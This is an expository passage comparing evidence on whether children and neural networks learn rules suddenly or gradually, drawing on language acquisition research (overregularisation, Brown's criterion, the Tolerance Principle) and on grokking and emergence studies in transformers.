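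On the paper test, the values of α did not form the single hump expected if children differed only by degrees. For 36% of people the best value was exactly 1, which means they ignored distance on these problems, and for many others it was near 0.5. In the game, the best value was 1 for only about 4% of people and near 0.5 for most. Hofman and colleagues conclude that a full account needs both rules and a graded weighing of the evidence.

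The game and the paper test differed in too many ways to tell which differences mattered. The online players were younger on average, had far more practice and less time, and received feedback and rewards. Class membership was related to age on the paper test and to practice in the game. Still, the comparison makes it risky to decide from one test whether a child uses rules, because the evidence for rules may depend partly on how the researcher asks the questions.

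### How far the answers can settle it

The children's answers rule out the simplest theories on both sides. If every child had applied Rule I or Rule II without error, there would have been no graded patterns and no scores between one and four. If every child had combined weight and distance in the same way and differed only in degree, such a large group would not have ignored distance altogether. The 1989 network also fails, because it cannot learn during a test.

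The remaining theories are much harder to tell apart by answers alone. A child with a growing sensitivity to distance may say "balance" until that sensitivity passes some threshold, and then switch. A child with an all-or-none rule may apply it only when she notices the distance, and so seem to have a graded sensitivity. Similarly, someone who adds weights and distances and compares the totals gives exactly the same answers as someone who gives the two differences equal weight and says "balance" only when they cancel. Schapiro and McClelland note that their type of network can produce the answers expected from addition without the extra time that a person doing sums should need. Solution times could therefore help distinguish the two.

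Schapiro and McClelland think that older children and adults who master the task may use an explicit rule, multiplying weight by distance, and that some younger children may use rules as well. But they argue that the change from Rule I to Rule II can usually be explained without explicit rules. The network is good support for this, though it shows only that gradual improvement can happen without a stored rule, not that gradual improvement is a sign that a rule is missing. The children who learned to count on had a general method, and the way they added still changed gradually.

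Even a perfect score would not have shown that the network had a rule for distance. It had trained on all 625 combinations of weights and pegs, so no problem in that range was new to it. It also had no input for a sixth peg, and Schapiro and McClelland had to leave out the children's problems that used one. A child who understands that the side with the greater distance goes down when the weights are equal can apply this to a longer beam straight away. Testing children on longer beams would therefore be a better way to find out whether they have the rule than measuring how abruptly they began to give right answers. With a network, researchers can also examine the connections to see how it arrives at an answer.

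## Grammar in children's speech and the criterion for an acquired rule

An experimenter can test whether a child has a rule for the balance scale by showing her a longer beam. Researchers who record children talking at home can't set tests like this, because the children choose what to say. But the recordings cover months or years, and researchers can use grammar to score them. Many English sentences require a particular word ending, and a listener can tell when a child has left it out.

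### Ninety per cent of the required forms

In *A First Language*, Brown (1973) followed the early speech of three children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah. Much of his work concerned small words and word endings, such as "the", the plural "-s" and the past-tense "-ed". He counted how often the children supplied each form where the grammar required it. A child who says "two dog", for example, has left out a required ending. According to Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990) in *Overregularization*, Brown credited a child with a form only when she supplied it in 90% of the places that required it over six successive hours of speech. The criterion therefore doesn't penalize a child for producing few past tenses if she rarely talks about the past. The 90% threshold is a convention, and reaching it need not mark any particular change in the child.

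Children can use a form inconsistently for a long time before then. Eve's recordings run from age 1;6 (one year and six months) to 2;3, and she never met the criterion for irregular past forms such as "came" in that time. Yet in three successive months near the start, she supplied 100%, 75% and 85% of them. At 2;6, another child, Abe, left the verb unmarked in 41% of the places that needed an irregular past form, as in "Yesterday I come", but he almost never did so after his third birthday. *Variability in children's use of grammatical morphemes* (Liebergott, Menyuk and colleagues, 1992) examined 11 forms in the speech of 42 children aged 25 to 35 months. The children varied widely in how consistently they used each form, even among samples with sentences of similar length. According to the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), children have typically acquired all the forms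 on Brown's list by about age four.

Brown's criterion measures how consistently a child uses a form, so it can give the wrong result about whether she has acquired the rule. A child who has the rule for "-ed" but applies it 60% of the time fails, and a child may pass without any rule if she has memorised "walked", "jumped" and every other past form she needs.

Omissions are also hard to interpret. Ambridge (2024), in *Language Acquisition*, gives several explanations for errors such as "He like cake". The child may be treating the -s ending as optional, or trying out different rules. Or she may have no rule for the ending and be repeating the end of a question she has heard, "Does he like cake?"

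### New words and wrong past tenses

Researchers can rule out memorising by testing whether a child can inflect words she has never heard. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a picture of an invented creature, told them it was a "wug", and then showed them two. Ambridge reports that 97% of children aged five and over said "wugs", as did 76% of younger children. For "tass" and "gutch", whose plurals need an extra syllable, only about 30% to 40% of either group gave the right form. The children may have learned the plural rule in parts, or they may have had no rule and formed "wugs" by analogy with "bugs" and "hugs", which is harder for "gutch" because so few familiar words rhyme with it.

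In everyday speech, the best-known evidence that children have learned a grammatical rule comes from their mistakes. English has about 180 irregular verbs, and children sometimes add "-ed" to them, as in "goed", "comed" and "feeled", which linguists call overregularisation. Marcus (1996), in *Why do children say "breaked"?*, points out that parents almost never make these errors, so children must be doing more than imitating. An error can be better evidence of a rule than a correct form, since a child could have memorised "walked" but is unlikely to have heard "goed".

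Recordings can also make a general rule look narrow. Adam used 780 different nouns with "a" or "the", but only 32% of them with both. Yang (2018) calculated in *Three Equations* that the expected figure would be 34% if Adam could combine either word freely with any noun. It is this low because most nouns turn up only a few times in any recording, and many occur mainly with one of the two words. For a large collection of adult writing, the expected figure was 26.5% and the actual figure was 25%. A low variety of combinations is therefore poor evidence that a child has memorised each combination and lacks a rule. It doesn't prove that the child has a rule either, and Ambridge notes that the argument over "a" and "the" continues.

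### Why accuracy falls when the rule arrives

Textbooks used to describe a stage at which children replace "came" with "comed" altogether. Marcus and colleagues checked this against some 11,500 irregular past forms in the recorded speech of 69 children. They measured

overregularisation rate = overregularised forms ÷ (overregularised forms + correct irregular past forms)

The median was 2.5%. The published version, *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), covers 83 children and gives the same median.

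A low average rate of overregularisation could hide a short period in which a child almost always made the error. A child who overregularised 96% of the time for one month, and never in the other 28, would average about 3%. But Adam overregularised only 6% of the time in his worst month, and Sarah 12% in hers. Adam also said "feeled" at 2;11 and again at 5;2, so his errors with that verb were not confined to one short period.

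Children got some verbs wrong much more often than the average suggests. Abe, who overregularised far more than the other children, got the past tense of "come" wrong in 54 of 73 uses, but that of "say" in only 3 of 280. Children also overregularise more when an experimenter asks for the past tense of a verb. In one experiment, five- and six-year-olds did so 49% of the time. Marcus and colleagues suggest that hearing "swing" just beforehand makes "swinged" more likely. An adult had recently used the verb's basic form before 10.4% of Abe's errors and 4.4% of his correct forms, which only weakly supports this explanation.

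Adam produced 424 correct irregular past forms before his first recorded error. If his error rate then had been the same as over the whole period, the probability of such a run would have been about 0.0006. Sarah's run was 253 forms, with a probability of about 0.0004. These calculations assume that one error doesn't affect the chance of another, but runs this long would still be unlikely with a fair amount of dependence. Adam had already used 15 of his 23 overregularised verbs correctly, so the errors weren't confined to new verbs.

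Marcus and colleagues explain the decline with a rule and an imperfect memory. The child stores "came" as the past tense of "come", and retrieving it blocks the rule that adds "-ed". When a younger child fails to retrieve "came", she leaves the verb as "come". Once she has the rule and treats past-tense marking as compulsory, she says "comed" instead. If her memory fails 4% of the time, her accuracy on the past forms she produces falls from 100% to 96% when she begins to apply the rule, even though her memory is no worse.

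Whether overregularisation counts as a decline in accuracy depends on the scoring. The overregularisation rate leaves out unmarked verbs, such as "come" in "Yesterday I come". If we count every sentence that needs a past tense, a child who switches from "Yesterday I come" to "Yesterday I comed" has replaced one error with another, so accuracy doesn't fall.

### A rule with a memory, or one network

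The explanation assumes two mental systems, which Pinker describes in *Words and Rules* as an associative memory for words and a set of rules that manipulate symbols. On this view, people remember "came" but can produce "walked" by adding "-ed" to "walk", and they can apply the same rule to any verb, whatever it sounds like.

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland challenged this view with a network that had no separate rule. Its input units represented fragments of a verb's sound, and its output units did the same for the past tense. The network first learned ten common verbs, eight of them irregular. The researchers then added 410 more, which made the full set about 80% regular. With so many examples of "-ed", the network began to overregularise irregular verbs it had previously got right, and then gradually recovered. An error like "comed" is therefore evidence that a learner has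 generalised, but not that it stores a rule.

Marcus and colleagues found no such surge of regular verbs in the children's speech. Adam added about 12 regular verbs a month to his recorded vocabulary before his first error and about 7 a month afterwards. A running count of vocabulary tends to slow down anyway, as fewer of the recorded words are new, so the researchers also estimated vocabulary from how often the same verbs reappeared, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. By that estimate, Adam's rate was almost unchanged, and Sarah's was much higher before her first error than after it.

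The 1986 network also did badly with new verbs. It got a third of the regular verbs in its final test wrong, and produced nothing for six of them, including "jump". Abe, by contrast, gave a past tense even to verbs he had made up, as in "eat lunched". In another experiment, children formed compounds such as "mice-eater" but never "rats-eater", and even those who said "mouses" avoided "mouses-eater". This suggests that children treat forms they remember differently from forms they build by rule.

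These results count against one early network, and Marcus and colleagues accept that a better-designed one might behave like a child. Their own theory has critics too. Ramscar and Yarlett note that its proponents usually assume the blocking mechanism is innate and specific to language, and argue that such a mechanism is needed only if one assumes that children learn grammar by testing hypotheses. Ambridge says that the debate petered out with both sides claiming victory.

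The two theories explain a gradual curve differently. If the child learns with a single network, gradual improvement is the learning itself, as the connections get stronger, and there may be no moment at which she acquires a rule. If she instead has a rule and a memory for irregular forms, she may gain the rule at one moment and still improve gradually, because she remembers those forms more reliably the more often she hears them. Abe made fewer errors on verbs whose past tense his parents used often, which fits this second theory, but a network also learns frequent verbs better. Marcus and colleagues allow that a child may apply a new rule unreliably at first, so a gradual rise in her use of "-ed" would not refute their theory either.

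### Grammars that compete

Yang proposed a theory in which the learner's options are discrete but her behaviour changes smoothly. In his variational model, a child has several possible grammars, each with a probability. For every sentence she hears, she picks one at random according to these probabilities and tries to analyse the sentence with it. Suppose grammar A has probability *p* and grammar B has probability *q*, and the child picks A. Then

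- if A succeeds, *p* becomes *p* + γ*q* and *q* becomes (1 − γ)*q*
- if A fails, *p* becomes (1 − γ)*p* and *q* becomes *q* + γ*p*

where γ sets the size of each adjustment. If she picks B, the same rules apply with A and B exchanged.

Suppose A is the grammar of the child's language and always succeeds, while B fails on a share *c* of sentences. Working out the average change over all the cases gives

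average *q* after *n* sentences = (1 − γ*c*)^*n* × starting *q*

This is the same smooth curve as for the untrained fruit-fly larvae. How quickly it changes depends on how often the child hears a sentence that B can't handle.

Yang applies the model to missing subjects. Children learning English say things like "want cookies" and leave out up to 30% of subjects. In Chinese, speakers can drop a subject when it is the topic of conversation, and Yang thinks that English-speaking children use such a grammar some of the time. Sentences like "It is going to rain" count against that grammar, because English requires "it" even though the word refers to nothing. Such sentences make up about 1.2% of what children hear, while about 10% of what Italian children hear is evidence that singles out the Italian way of dropping subjects. If γ were 0.01, the probability of the wrong grammar would halve about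 every 5,800 sentences in English and every 700 in Italian. Italian and Chinese children do use subjects the way adults do by about age two, and English-speaking children only at three or later.

This difference in timing doesn't show that the child has separate grammars, because a single graded habit could also change at a speed that depends on the evidence. The pattern of omissions is more informative. Chinese speakers can drop the subject after moving an expression such as "tomorrow" to the front of the sentence, but not after moving the object there. Adam's questions followed the same pattern. Of the 120 questions in which he left out the subject, 114 used words like "where", "how" or "why", as in "Where go?". He left it out in only 6 of the 215 questions that asked about the object, such as "What he want?". If he had been forgetting subjects at random, he should have dropped more of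 them in these questions.

On this account, Adam mixed grammars much as the children who added numbers mixed strategies. He could use the English grammar steadily more often, even though on each occasion he either used it or didn't.

### How many exceptions a rule can survive

Under Yang's Tolerance Principle, "-ed" becomes a general past-tense rule only when no more than *N*/ln *N* of the *N* verbs a child knows are exceptions. For *N* = 100, ln 100 is about 4.61 and the limit is 21.7, so the rule can have at most 21 exceptions. The permitted share of exceptions shrinks as vocabulary grows, from 40% of 10 verbs to 14.4% of 1,000.

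The formula assumes, as Friedman and colleagues explain, that the learner checks a word against every known exception before applying the rule, so she must search the whole list of exceptions for each regular word. If there are too many exceptions, she would save time by storing every word in one list, with the most common first. Because of how word frequencies fall off, an average search through such a list of *N* words takes roughly *N*/ln *N* steps. The rule therefore saves time only while there are fewer exceptions than that.

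A child who learns verbs one at a time can still cross this limit at a definite moment. Yang looked for that moment in recordings of Adam. When Adam first said "feeled", at 2;11, he had used 300 verbs, 57 of them irregular. The limit for 300 verbs is about 53 irregulars, so Adam was slightly over it. Yang suggests that the recordings missed some of his rarer regular verbs. Another 31 would raise the limit to 57.

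The verb counts by Marcus and colleagues for the same child fit the formula much less well. In the month before the error, they count 185 verbs for Adam, 68 of them irregular, when the limit is 35. The formula would allow 68 exceptions only if he had more than 400 verbs. Even in his last recordings, after two years of overregularising, they count 99 irregular verbs out of 382, when the limit is 64. The two counts must differ in what they include. Since the result depends so heavily on how the verbs are counted, Adam's record is not good evidence for the formula.

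Experiments with invented languages avoid this problem because the researchers decide what the learner hears. The infants who learned a word-order rule with five exceptions in 16 sentences, but not with six, did about equally well when 69%, 80% or 100% of sentences followed the rule, and about equally badly at 50% and 62.5%. Friedman and colleagues also describe a 2016 experiment in which children aged five to seven either generalised a rule or didn't, as the principle predicts, while adults tended to match the frequencies they had heard. These results suggest that children generalise all-or-none, but the comparisons don't follow any child over time.

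Friedman and colleagues used BabyBERTa, a small language model designed to learn from about as much language as a child might hear. Their training sentences consisted of three invented words followed by the same words in a new order. In the rule-following sentences, the order changed from ABC to BAC, and in the exceptions it changed to ACB. They gave each trained model 1,000 pairs of sentences made from new words and recorded whether it assigned a higher probability to the rule-following sentence than to one with an order that never appeared in training.

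Accuracy fell gradually as the share of exceptions rose, with no significant drop at Yang's limit. Repetition also mattered, although under the principle only the number of different examples should count. With 4,000 sentences, the models learned nothing from four passes through the training data but a good deal from ten. In a second experiment, on strings of ones and zeros that usually began with a one, accuracy again fell gradually.

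This is good evidence that the Tolerance Principle doesn't describe how BabyBERTa learns, but weaker evidence about whether the model had a rule. In the second experiment, a model could have scored 100% just by learning that strings begin with a one more often than with a zero, while still giving exceptions a substantial probability. A test that made the models produce strings would have distinguished a firm rule from a preference for the more common pattern.

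### Two dates for the same child

Brown's criterion and the first overregularisation can give quite different dates for when a child acquired the past tense. Marcus and colleagues report both for Adam, Sarah and Eve:

| Child | First recorded overregularisation | 90% criterion for irregular past forms |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 2;11 | Shortly after 2;11 |
| Sarah | 2;10 | About 2;11 |
| Eve | 1;8 | Not reached by 2;3 |

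The choice of criterion hardly matters for Adam and Sarah, but it makes a difference of at least seven months for Eve. At 1;8 she had already added "-ed" to a verb that doesn't take it, yet by Brown's standard she still hadn't mastered irregular past forms when the recordings ended.

The dates partly measure different things, because an error such as "falled" is evidence about the rule for "-ed", while the percentages in the table measure how reliably a child marks irregular verbs. The 1992 version instead compares the first errors with children's marking of regular verbs, and finds that the errors appear when children begin to mark regular verbs reliably.

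Both dates also depend on how much speech the researchers recorded. Eve had produced only eight correct irregular past forms before her first error, so her early percentages are based on very few verbs. A child's first error also probably comes after she has learned the rule. A child who has the rule and overregularises 2.5% of the time still has an 8% chance of making no errors in her first 100 irregular past forms. So Sarah may have had the rule for some time before she said "heared" at 2;10.

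## Small networks trained on known rules

Researchers who train a small network write the rule and choose the training examples, so they know which test items are new. They can also retrain the network from another random seed, go back to any checkpoint, and sometimes remove part of the network to see what it was doing. In contrast, nobody knows exactly which verbs Sarah had heard before she said "heared", and nobody can repeat her childhood to see whether she would say it at the same age.

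### A rule that formed before accuracy jumped

The best-known result from such experiments seems to strongly support the idea that learners acquire rules suddenly. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small sets of artificial problems, holding some problems out of training. The networks soon got the training problems right, while their accuracy on the held-out problems stayed near chance. In some cases, after much more training, accuracy on the held-out problems rose to 100%. They called this late rise grokking.

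Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how one such network got its answers. As *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, it was a small transformer that learned addition on a loop of 113 numbers, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network treated numbers as angles. To add *a* and *b*, it combined their angles using a formula from trigonometry:

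cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Here *w* is 2π/113 multiplied by a whole number *k*, called the frequency. The network then scored each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. If *k* is 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. If *k* is 40, the same wrong answer scores −0.61. The network added up the scores for a few key frequencies, which gave the right answer a clearly higher total than the wrong ones. This method works for every pair of numbers on the loop, so it is a rule for that task.

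Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's method, they could measure how much of it was already present at earlier checkpoints. They used two progress measures. For restricted loss, they removed every frequency except the key ones, which left only the rule. For excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies. Memorised answers depend a little on all the frequencies, so removing a few leaves them mostly intact. Excluded loss on the training items therefore measures how well the network can do from memory.

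The course slides *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) set out how these measures changed in three phases:

| Phase | Excluded loss (memory) | Restricted loss (rule) | Loss on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Falls | Still high | High |
| Circuit formation | Rises | Starts to fall | Still high |
| Cleanup | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

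The jump came in the last phase, after the network had built the rule. Weight decay, which steadily pulls every connection toward zero during training, gradually removed the memorised answers.

This network used both its mechanisms at once and added their scores, whereas a child who knows two strategies uses one or the other on a given sum. On a new pair, the memorising part doesn't help and may favour a wrong answer. If it gives a wrong answer 5 points and the rule gives the right answer 2, the network gets the sum wrong. If the memorising part's score then falls to 3 and the rule's rises to 4, the network gets it right. If this happens for most new pairs at about the same time, accuracy jumps even though both parts have changed gradually.

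The evidence that the network used this method is good. According to a Bau Lab summary, removing the key frequencies hurt the network's performance, while removing the other 95% improved it. Such tests matter because a pattern inside a network may have no function. In *Convergent Evolution*, an older type of network had stronger periodic patterns in its representations of numbers than a transformer did, but a simple classifier could not use them to tell odd numbers from even ones. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same three phases in networks that learned other mathematical operations.

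*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Someone watching during training would not have known which frequencies to keep. The measures are good evidence of how this rule formed, but no one could have used them to predict the jump in accuracy.

Whether a jump happens at all depends on the training. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) eliminated grokking on artificial problems of this kind and produced it on image, language and molecule tasks, where it is unusual. They traced the delay to the overall size of a network's weights (the strengths of its connections). A network with large weights can fit its training items, but it does well on new ones only when its weights are in a middle range. If they start too large, it generalises only after they shrink.

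### Smooth addition and sudden addition

*Convergent Evolution* describes transformers with about 300 million parameters, trained on addition from random weights. On nine-digit addition, training and test accuracy both rose smoothly with both training methods, with no sign of grokking. On three-digit addition, accuracy jumped under one seed and stayed at chance under another.

The three-digit task included only sums up to 999, which gives about 500,000 different problems, and the network was trained on each problem in its training set roughly a thousand times. With the seed that failed, it never even got all its training sums right. Each method was run with only two seeds, which is too few to show how often such a network would succeed.

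*Convergent Evolution* attributes the difference to how numbers were split into symbols. Each symbol held up to three digits, so a nine-digit number became three symbols. To add two such numbers, a network has to add three digits at a time and carry, with each result wrapping round at 1,000, which pushes it toward representing numbers periodically. In the three-digit task, every number was one symbol and nothing had to wrap round. An experiment with six-digit sums supports this explanation. Networks developed periodic representations when each number was split into two symbols, but not when most numbers were a single symbol. The repetition of the three-digit sums may also have mattered, since it makes memorising easier.

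The smooth curve for nine-digit addition can't have come from memorising whole sums. There are about 8 × 10^17 pairs of nine-digit numbers, so nearly all the long sums in the test must have been new. But there are only a million pairs of three-digit chunks, and the training data could hold more than 200 million sums, so the network could have memorised the sum of every pair of chunks and learned to carry between them. It could still have learned a rule, because people who add in columns also rely on a memorised table of single-digit sums. The rule would be a general one for addition if the network could apply the same steps to any number of chunks.

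Longer numbers would test this, but the numbers in training had one to nine digits, and *Convergent Evolution* reports no test beyond that range. We can't assume the network would have passed. Zhao and colleagues trained single-layer networks to add, and these were perfectly accurate on new sums of the lengths they had trained on but failed on longer ones. The nine-digit result therefore shows that a network can smoothly learn a procedure that covers a huge number of new cases, but not that it smoothly learned addition for numbers of any length.

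### Separating the rule from memory

A network partway up a smooth curve may be learning a rule and memorising at the same time. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* reports signs of this in a task that biologists use to compare stretches of DNA. The network saw two strings of five letters and had to fill in a six-by-six table of scores. The first row and column follow a fixed pattern. Every other entry is the largest of three numbers:

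- the entry diagonally up and to the left, plus 5 if the two letters match or minus 4 if they don't
- the entry above, minus 5
- the entry to the left, minus 5

An answer counted as correct only if the whole table was right. The researchers also attached four random bits to each table. The network could get these bits right only by memorising them.

Early in training, accuracy on the training tables was roughly the sum of accuracy on new tables and accuracy on the random bits. For example, if the network got 20% of new tables and 10% of the random bits right, it would get about 30% of the training tables right. With larger training sets, the network fitted the tables before it fitted the much shorter strings of random bits, which would be surprising if it had been memorising the tables too.

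The sum is only a rough guide, because the network may memorise random bits at a different speed from tables. The relation also stops holding later, when the network gets nearly all new tables right but is still memorising bits. And 20% accuracy on new tables does not mean that the network has learned a fifth of the rule, since a single error makes a whole table wrong, just as it does in a twenty-digit addition.

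In other experiments, networks learned the rule before they began memorising. Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, trained networks to generate patterns of 36 black and white cells. They divided the cells into equal groups, each of which had to contain an even number of black cells. With groups of three, a random pattern has a 1 in 4,096 chance of obeying the rule. The share of valid patterns rose sharply from that level to nearly 100%, and the network began to copy whole training patterns only much later. Learning the rule took about 1,000 training steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. Copying began at about the same step whatever the rule, but later when there were more training patterns.

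With groups of nine or more cells, no network learned the rule within a million steps. Valid patterns still became more common, because the networks increasingly reproduced their training data. The first observer described at the beginning would be right here, since accuracy rose gradually and the networks had not learned the rule. But Wang, Finn and Liu could not have known this from the curve alone, without comparing the generated patterns with the training set as they did.

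Even the successful networks may not have learned a rule for even numbers. A group of three cells has only four valid arrangements, so a network could memorize all four and combine them in new ways. For groups of up to 12 cells, most of the valid groups the networks generated had appeared in training.

### Patterns that training never showed

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, designed a task that a model could not solve just by recombining familiar pieces. A small transformer had to predict how a row of 101 cells, each 0 or 1, would change from one step to the next. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Gray chose one of the eight possible three-cell patterns and never gave the network the correct result for it.

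Judging by similar cases gives the wrong answer here. Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, which gives 1. The patterns most like it, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0. Gray proved that several standard methods that predict from similar examples must fail on the hidden pattern. The network did have indirect evidence, because it had to predict four steps in a row. If it got a hidden cell wrong at one step, it would make errors in neighbouring cells at the next, and training corrected some of those errors.

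After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 networks had succeeded on the hidden pattern, and average accuracy was 10.6%. Gray then trained networks for 220 passes on patterns where networks had failed at first. Of these, 47 of 60 succeeded, and average accuracy was 71.5%. In another version, each cell depended on five cells, and each network saw results for 24 of the 32 patterns. All ten networks succeeded. Gray also checked the calculation inside two networks that got every hidden case right and found that it matched the odd-or-even rule.

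Most networks failed almost completely and a few did very well, so the average of 10.6% does not describe a typical network. Even the successful networks were not always perfect. If all the accuracy in the second experiment had come from the 47 that succeeded, they would have averaged about 91%.

Accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near zero until a network got about 85% of the visible cells right, and then rose sharply. Gray suggests that before this point the network makes so many errors that it can't detect the ones caused by the hidden pattern. In a second task, networks had to identify a pair of operations that had never appeared together in training. Here the results varied by degrees from seed to seed instead of being all-or-none, and average accuracy was between 28% and 73% for the four pairs Gray studied most closely.

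### How averages over seeds become smooth

An average over random seeds can hide jumps, just as an average over people can. Suppose every trained network scores either 0% or 100%, and the share scoring 100% is 10% for small networks, 30% for medium ones and 60% for large ones. Average accuracy then rises gradually with size, from 10% to 30% to 60%. The most common score is 0% at the first two sizes and 100% at the third, so a researcher who trains one network per size will probably see a jump somewhere.

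Zhao and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain network size, while the average rose more smoothly. The share of networks that scored above 20% generally grew gradually, as did those networks' average accuracy.

Success seems to have become possible more suddenly. The first highly successful networks appeared when Zhao and colleagues increased the number of layers from two to three or, in networks with more layers, when they gave each layer a second attention head, a component that selects which earlier symbols to use. Networks had to be considerably larger before most of those at a given size succeeded. The networks still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst digit of each answer, so exact-match scoring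 did not create the split.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same effect in language models trained on ordinary text. They studied Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One test gave the model a string of numbers, repeated most of the string, and asked for the next number. Some of the smaller models never solved it. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes solved it, but at different points in training. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an article about these experiments, adds that models of the same size had similar overall loss but quite different abilities.

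In one 410-million-parameter model, the probability of the right number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose sharply to about 0.6. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and put them into the checkpoint just before it. The earlier model then did nearly as well as the later one. This is strong evidence that the earlier model did poorly because it had not yet learned where to attend, though they had picked the 16 heads for having the largest effects.

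These jumps were measured coarsely. The checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so a change spread over several hundred steps would look instantaneous. The main tests also used a single prompt for each task, partly because the timing varied slightly from prompt to prompt. A score averaged over many prompts would therefore rise more gradually. Success at copying the string in one prompt also doesn't show that the model has learned a procedure that works for any string.

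Baherwani and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks, including one in which each cell in a row changed according to its own state and those of its neighbours. The networks learned this smoothly when rows were short. With longer rows, they made no progress for a long time and then improved abruptly. With 512 cells, they did not learn at all in the time allowed. When the researchers nudged attention toward the right neighbours, the networks learned almost immediately, even with 512 cells. The kind of rule was the same throughout, so whether learning looked smooth or sudden depended on how hard it was to find the relevant cells.

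### Skills gained in jumps and by degrees

One network can gain some skills suddenly and others gradually. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained on sequences of up to 200 facts such as "kb = i". The letters stood for members of a mathematical group, a set with an operation that combines any two members into a third. The letters' meanings changed with every sequence, so the network had to work out each answer from the other facts in the sequence. For example, if it has seen "dc = c", it can infer that d leaves other members unchanged, as 0 does in addition, so the answer to "dp =" must be p.

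Todd and colleagues tested each way of finding an answer separately. The network abruptly learned to copy an answer from an earlier fact, and soon began to copy from facts with the letters swapped, using "ck = f" to answer "kc =". It then improved more gradually at two other skills, recognising the member that leaves others unchanged and ruling out answers that would contradict earlier facts. Given 50 facts, it eventually reached 99% and 97% on these. It learned to chain several facts together last, and got only about 60% of those problems right. The skills appeared in the same order in other training runs.

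The network suddenly learned to copy answers from facts with the letters swapped, which is partly a shortcut. The order of the letters matters in some groups, so copying can give the wrong answer there, but the part of the network responsible for copying still pushed the output towards the copied letter. The network gradually learned to recognise the member that leaves others unchanged, which is much closer to a rule because it works in every group. After training, the network was also nearly perfect on eight-member groups that were not in its training data.

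The network had learned this second skill in two parts. One part raised the scores of both letters in the question, and the other lowered the score of the letter that leaves others unchanged. The network learned the first part early, and at that stage it got about 50% of these questions right, compared with about 6% for random guessing among the 16 letters. It was applying half of the rule to every question, although the score alone could suggest that it was applying the whole rule half the time. Todd and colleagues tested this account by artificially strengthening the signal for the first part on other questions, and the network began to favour both letters there too.

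### When accuracy falls as a rule takes hold

Learning a rule can also make a learner worse at some items, as when a child starts to say "goed". Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, compared people and networks on a task whose rule has exceptions. In the first experiment, 207 people sorted pictures of eight bugs into "good" and "bad". One feature, such as the shape of the wings, gave the right answer for six of the bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. The researchers also trained a small network for each person on the same 240 trials that person saw.

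When both kinds of bug appeared throughout, people got only 44% of the exceptions right in the first block of 48 trials, significantly below the 50% expected from guessing. The networks' average accuracy on exceptions also fell to 44%, around trial 70, and stayed below chance until trial 139, while their accuracy on the other bugs was rising. Overall accuracy can hide such a fall. Someone who moves from guessing to using the one feature on every trial goes from 50% to 75% overall, but from 50% to 0% on the exceptions.

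Below-chance accuracy suggests that learners were applying what they had learned from the six regular bugs to the other two, since neither guessing nor incomplete memorising would be expected to produce it. Rubruck and colleagues could see this directly in the networks, where the internal representations of the exceptions were arranged early in training as if those bugs followed the rule. In the third block, 48% of people answered as if they used the one feature alone, and 25% as if they used it but also knew the exceptions. About a fifth of those who seemed to know the exceptions in one block gave a different pattern of answers in the next.

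A larger drop in accuracy could come before better learning. Networks that began with only regular bugs and were gradually introduced to exceptions dropped to 22% accuracy on the exceptions, but ended up better at them than networks that had seen both kinds from the start. Among people trained in the same order, 65% knew both the rule and the exceptions at the final test, compared with 44% of those who had seen both kinds throughout.

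The networks match people closely partly because Rubruck and colleagues fitted them to people's accuracy. They chose the networks' learning speed and noise level, and had them answer at random on 30% of trials, to make the match as close as possible. The networks' curves are therefore weak evidence that people learn in the same way. The task also had only eight bugs, all of which appeared in training, so a learner could reach a good final score by memorising each one.

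### From small networks to large ones

A network that groks sees the same small set of problems many times, so it can memorise them before it finds the rule, whereas a large language model mostly trains on new text. *Convergent Evolution* reports that periodic representations of numbers developed smoothly in a model trained on ordinary text, and suggests that this difference in training data is the reason. Grokking may therefore be a poor guide to how a large model usually learns arithmetic.

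A small network also has only one task, and its designers usually choose one with a compact rule. A large model learns thousands of things at once and may do well enough on many of them with a collection of narrow shortcuts (a "bag of heuristics"). Researchers also find it much harder to work out how a large model gets its answers. Even in the algebra experiments, where the researchers designed the task themselves, the methods they identified did not explain all of the network's correct answers.

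Training a large model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so we know little about how much its abilities depend on the random seed. Zhao and colleagues had to approximate separate runs by resetting part of an existing model. In the Pythia experiments, the larger models solved the copying task under every seed. Chance may matter less for skills that are easy for a model of a given size, but we don't know how much it matters for skills the model can barely learn.

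Gray similarly accepts that the experiments prove what transformers can do, but not what any particular language model does. This is enough to test a claim about all learners, such as the claim that a learner with a smooth curve has not acquired a rule. The algebra network is a good counterexample, because it gradually learned to recognise the member of a group that leaves the others unchanged and could do so in new groups. Results from small networks can't show how often a large model with a smooth curve has learned a rule.

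## Arithmetic and grammar in large language models

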